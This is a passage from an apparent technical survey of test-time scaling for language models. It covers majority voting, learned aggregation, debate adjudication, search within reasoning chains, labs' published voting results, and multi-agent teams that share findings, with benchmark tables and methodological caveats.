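
Unlike a vote, AggLM can return an answer that none of the solutions gave. In one example, all eight solutions to a geometry problem were wrong, but AggLM found the correct answer, 510. Its reasoning contained several expressions of doubt, and at one point it considered changing to 508 because one solution had given it.

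These results cover only competition mathematics, with 30 problems per test. For other kinds of task, Marina and colleagues' ranking model is an alternative that needs less computation. It uses the length of an answer, its share of the votes, its similarity to the other answers, and two measures of how consistent the reasoning is. It clearly beat voting on PopQA and HotpotQA, but on MATH-500 it was only about as good as other methods. Its features can also favor a wrong answer. On the question about the novel *Intensity*, the wrong answer, Stephen King, won the vote and was also the most similar to the other answers.

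### Overturning the vote in a debate

When several different models answer a question, a program can look for signs that the minority has the better argument. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions. The debates ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of these (25.5%). Choosing the dissenter's answer in those 175 cases would have raised overall accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

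The dissenter was usually wrong, so a program that overturns votes has to be selective. It raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong. He et al. trained a small classifier to decide when to overturn the vote, using 22 features of each debate, such as whether the dissenter kept the same position throughout and whether either side introduced new arguments. Of the classifier's changes that affected accuracy, 81.2% corrected a wrong answer, and accuracy rose on all six benchmarks.

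An ordinary language model that read the same debates and chose the winner made the results worse. He et al. conclude that a judge that isn't a language model is safer, but eight of their classifier's features come from GPT-4o's assessment of the arguments. The classifier's advantage is more likely that it learned from known answers when to distrust the majority. He et al. chose its threshold separately for each benchmark to give the largest gain on the same questions they tested it on, so it might do less well on new ones.

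A language model can learn this task too. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) arrange the agents' reasoning in a tree, where shared steps form a common path and disagreements form branches. At each branch, a judge compares the next few steps on either side. They trained this judge on pairs of branches where they knew which one led to the correct answer, and varied which side had more support so that the judge could not rely on the majority.

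Across four debate systems and four benchmarks, this was on average about three points more accurate than voting. When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, it found the correct answer on 65% of questions from GSM8K and 82% from AMC, which draws on American mathematics competitions. Majority voting gets all of these questions wrong by definition. The tests used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which produce more wrong majorities to correct than today's strongest models would.

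## Voting and search in reasoning models and deployed systems

Since 2024, AI companies have trained models to do some of the search themselves. A reasoning model can try an approach, check it and abandon it within one chain of thought, without an outside program to score and prune partial solutions. Voting can still improve such a model's answers, but recent announcements from OpenAI and Google mostly report a single score per test.

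### How a model learns to search within a chain

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version of its reasoning model. For each training question, the model wrote 16 solutions, and a program rewarded those with a correct final answer and the required format. Training then raised the probability of the better solutions and lowered that of the worse ones.

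The size of each change depended on (r − mean) ÷ standard deviation, where r is a solution's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group of 16, so a right solution had a larger effect when right solutions were rare. For example, if four solutions are right and earn one point each, and the rest earn zero, the formula gives +1.73 for each right solution and −0.58 for each wrong one.

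R1-Zero's reward did not depend on how the model reasoned. Training favoured checking and backtracking, probably because a model that catches its own mistakes is more likely to reach the right answer. Its chains grew longer during training, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. An intermediate version of the model once squared both sides of an equation, began to expand the result, then wrote "wait" and started again from the original equation.

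When a model tries again within a chain, it still has the failed attempt in its context and can take what went wrong into account. Separate branches in Tree of Thoughts (ToT) don't have this advantage. But within a single chain, no program forces the model to leave a bad line of reasoning.

DeepSeek-R1 generates more reasoning for harder questions. On 366 competition problems from 2024, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

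OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a similar ability in o1, which learned to "try a different approach when the current one isn't working". *o1 a technical primer* argues that o1 searches only in this way, without an explicit search algorithm. This is an outsider's hypothesis, and OpenAI shows users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

### Whether this replaces an external tree

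On 366 competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. GPT-4o, which was not trained as a reasoning model, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. A vote over 16 GPT-4o samples hardly improved its score, although 16 samples take about 11,400 tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the fact that independent samples can't build on one another. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching within a chain.

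DeepSeek also tried using Monte Carlo tree search to train its language model, but gave it up. The number of possible continuations was far larger than in chess, and limiting them left the search stuck on mediocre solutions. It was also hard to train a model to score partial solutions accurately. DeepSeek says tree search can still improve answers when a good scoring model already exists.

*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) tested such a search on a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. A small scoring model guided the search. The search and the vote each had a budget of 64 samples.

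| Test | One chain | Vote | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.4% | 80.6% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.9% | 67.0% | 59.6% |
| HMMT 2024 | 36.4% | 40.6% | 46.7% |
| HMMT 2025 | 36.5% | 50.1% | 51.1% |
| Average | 49.8% | 59.6% | 61.0% |

Voting and tree search each added about ten points to the score of a model that already searched within its chains, so both still helped. Tree search had little advantage over voting on average, and it did worse on AIME 2025. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) likewise found that voting beat several more complex methods on reasoning models. Planning tasks may be different, since ToT doubled the number of problems a reasoning model solved in Hamm and Ajanovic's Blocksworld test.

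Long chains can also fail in ways that a fresh sample might avoid. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) shows R1 following a wrong approach to an AIME problem and never recovering. On a multiplication problem, R1 found the right product but failed to confirm it.

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 improved with longer chains only up to the lengths they had used in training, but believes that some newer models keep improving beyond their training lengths. Sampling several chains uses more computation without making any of them longer.

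### Laboratories' own figures for voting

OpenAI and DeepSeek both published voting results for AIME 2024. The table includes three smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, marked "R1-distilled".

| Model | One sample | Vote | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 4.1 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 12.1 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 50.4% | 80.0% | 29.6 |
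| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 70.0% | 86.7% | 16.7 |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 8.9 |
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 86.7% | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 86.7% | 6.9 |

OpenAI's votes and those for the distilled models used 64 samples per question, while DeepSeek's training chart for R1-Zero shows votes over 16 samples. The pattern resembles the one on GSM8K, where models with middling accuracy gained the most.

Voting over DeepSeek-R1's samples came close to the best result possible from them. At least one of 64 samples was correct on 27 of the 30 problems (90.0%), and the vote was right on 26, so perfect selection would have added only about one problem. OpenAI's o1 reached 93% with 1,000 samples and a trained scoring function, but OpenAI doesn't explain in its post how it trained that function.

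R1-Zero's gain from voting is either 15.7 or 8.8 points, depending on which single-sample score is used. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes 71.0%, probably from an earlier version of DeepSeek's paper, while the current version gives 77.9%. Both give 86.7% with voting.

Voting helped o1 much less on GPQA Diamond. Its accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.0%, about one more correct answer out of 198 questions, though it fell slightly on the biology questions. The test's four-option format may partly explain the smaller gain.

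Recent announcements give less information about voting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists one score per model for most tests, the highest at any level of reasoning effort. Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, so a vote could add at most four percentage points. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering software, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and reached 99.2% coverage within four attempts.

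Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* reports single-attempt scores unless it states otherwise. But Deep Think is designed to reason in parallel, so one attempt may contain several chains. If it does, its score is not comparable with that of a single chain from an ordinary model.

### Choosing programs at an olympiad

OpenAI described selection more fully when it entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The model had ten hours to solve six problems and could submit up to 50 programs for each. OpenAI's system wrote many more candidates and chose among them using the contest's public tests, tests the model had written, and a trained scoring function.

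The system scored 213 points. Submitting programs at random would have scored 156, so selection added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score was 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. The model could therefore write much better programs than the system selected.

This report is unusually informative because it compares selection with random choice from the same model. But it doesn't separate the contributions of the tests and the scoring function, or compare them with a vote over program outputs.

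### Products that reason in parallel

Several companies sell a slower version of a model for difficult questions. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) states that the system uses "parallel thinking" and reinforcement learning to test several hypotheses at once. This description does not specify whether the final answer comes from a vote, a scoring model or a new chain that combines the others.

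OpenAI's descriptions are vaguer. Its *o3-pro* page says only that the model "uses more compute to think harder". GPT-5's pro version ran the standard reasoning model with a setting for parallel computation. OpenAI has since made "pro" an option for its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, and its launch post for Astra names a Pro version without explaining how it works.

Some systems divide a task instead of repeating it. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Astra can delegate parts of a task to other agents that work in parallel. If one agent searches the literature while another writes code, voting does not apply because their results are not competing answers.

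Measuring how much parallel reasoning adds would require running the same model with the same tools and the same number of tokens, once with the company's method and once with a plain vote. Published comparisons can fall far short of this. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* page reports 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The model versions differ, so the 53.5-point gap can't be credited to Deep Think's method alone.

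Outside researchers have trouble running a better test. For *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, Epoch AI had to use Google's app, which could also search the web and run code, because developers had no direct access to the model. The public version was also only a variation of the system that had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so that score is not evidence about the product.

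### A vote among three reasoning models

Rathva (2026) published complete settings for a much smaller test in *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction*, a workshop paper at the ICLR machine learning conference. Three open reasoning models each wrote one greedy chain for each of 15 competition problems. QwQ-32B and Phi-4-Reasoning-14B solved four problems each, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B solved three. Rathva reports that a majority vote corrected no errors and replaced one correct answer with a wrong one.

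Voting could hardly have helped. All three models failed on ten of the problems, so no rule for choosing among their answers could have scored above five. Even if their errors had been independent, three models that each fail 75% of the time would fail to produce a correct majority about 84% of the time.

Most of the failures came from a length limit. Rathva stopped each chain after 4,096 tokens, less than half of what DeepSeek-R1 used on an average competition problem. Only 12 of the 45 chains finished, and 11 of those were correct. None of the 33 unfinished chains gave a correct answer. The study is good evidence that voting can't repair chains cut off too early, but weak evidence about voting when reasoning models have enough tokens to finish.

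Two other results are more relevant to search within a chain. When Rathva doubled the limit for one problem, QwQ-32B proposed 34, showed that 34 was wrong, and submitted it anyway. The correct answer was 797. The models also checked each other's solutions in 90 attempts but never recovered a correct answer. On one problem, all three models correctly answered 116, then rejected that answer when acting as checkers.

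### Agents that share findings as they work

AI agents can work on a task for hours or days, running programs and observing the results. Running several agents independently wastes some of this work, because one agent's discoveries can't help the others. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do better when they share findings as they work.

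The agents were copies of the same model, with no manager or assigned roles. Each had its own context and working directory, and all of them could read and write a shared log. Each agent had instructions to start with a different approach, publish measured results, and adopt another agent's approach only if it was clearly better. An agent that switched still had to keep one meaningful variation of its own.

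Park and colleagues tested mainly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 public games in which an agent must work out the rules by playing. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and compared the results of agent teams with the best result from independent agents.

| Number of agents | Team, games solved | Independent, games solved | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13 |
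| 5 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 33 |

It therefore took 4.3 to 6.6 times as many independent agents to perform as well as a team. Agents in a team each used more tokens, but the larger group of independent agents still used 3.8 to 4.9 times as many tokens in total.

The advantage came from very few games. Teams of five solved only four of the 25, and two of those accounted for 33 of their 40 successes. On one of the two, the team succeeded in 65% of its trials, while all 64 independent agents failed. GPT-6 Astra now scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so the low scores reflect the older model, but the comparison between teams and independent agents still holds for the older model.

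Park and colleagues compared the teams with best-of-k, which is best-of-n with k agents, because each task provides a score. Voting would have been too weak a baseline because it would discard a success that only one agent in 13 achieved. On tasks such as writing a program, there would also be few matching outputs to count.

In the packing task, agents wrote a program to fit irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. The best of 20 three-agent teams scored 0.945, and the best of 60 independent agents scored 0.883 with the same total agent-hours. In another task, agents tried to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. A team of four reached 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents. These are the best results from a few runs, so they are better evidence of what a team can achieve than of what it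 usually achieves.

### Why sharing can help, and when it does not

Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model of a task that needs several improvements in sequence. Suppose that agent A would need 1, 5 and 2 hours to find three improvements, and agent B would need 4, 1 and 4. If they work independently, A finishes first, after 8 hours. If they share each improvement as soon as one of them finds it, they need only 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 hours.

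In general, a group of independent agents finishes when its fastest member completes every step, while a team that shares progress finishes after the sum of the fastest times for each step. With only one step, the two times are equal. The model also depends on agents being able to recognise an improvement, pass it on without delay and keep searching in different ways. If they all copy the same approach, extra agents add little.

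Independent agents did better than communicating agents in two situations. The first was with small budgets, where the time spent on coordination outweighed its benefits. On ARC-AGI-3, independent agents led until each had written roughly 400,000 tokens. The second was when five communicating agents had to share the action budget of one. They did worse than a single agent on both games tested.

The other exception was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks where agents often can't tell whether an intermediate result is good. A single agent solved 52.5% of the tasks, a team of two solved 60.7%, and at least one of two independent agents solved 62.4%. The last figure assumes perfect selection by the official grader, whereas the team had to submit one result. The 1.7-point gap between the last two figures is less than two tasks, so it is weak evidence that communication hurt performance.

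*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found similarly mixed results with four agents. Groups that communicated scored 13% higher than groups that worked independently on one task and slightly lower on another. Progress slowed in both kinds of group as the agents' sessions grew.

### Sampling several teams

Communication between agents and best-of-k selection can work together. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided 100 agents into ten separate teams of ten and kept the best team's result. The agents used the open model Qwen3.8-27B and had 12 hours each. The 12 tasks included mathematical proofs and software for graphics chips. The ten teams beat 100 independent agents on ten of the 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where it was tested.

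The expected best result depends on the average score and on how much the scores vary. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 is about 2.51 standard deviations above the average and the best of ten about 1.54. On a task that involved classifying points in a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5:

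- The expected best of 100 agents is 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7.
- The expected best of ten teams is 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1.

The teams' higher average outweighs the smaller number of attempts. The measured advantage was 17%, while this calculation predicts 13%. A single team of 100 produces only one result, so it gets no benefit from repeated attempts.

The calculation predicted the better method on nine of the 12 tasks. It worked less well when scores were far from normally distributed, for example because many agents had failed completely. The comparisons at 100 agents used only ten teams per task, so another ten might have changed some of the closer results.

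Wang, Chen and colleagues found smaller gains with the stronger model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on tasks that were easy for it, because single agents soon reached the top score. Giving each team a manager to assign the work made the results worse. Like Park and colleagues, they chose tasks where a program could score every attempt, so neither experiment shows how to choose the best team without one.
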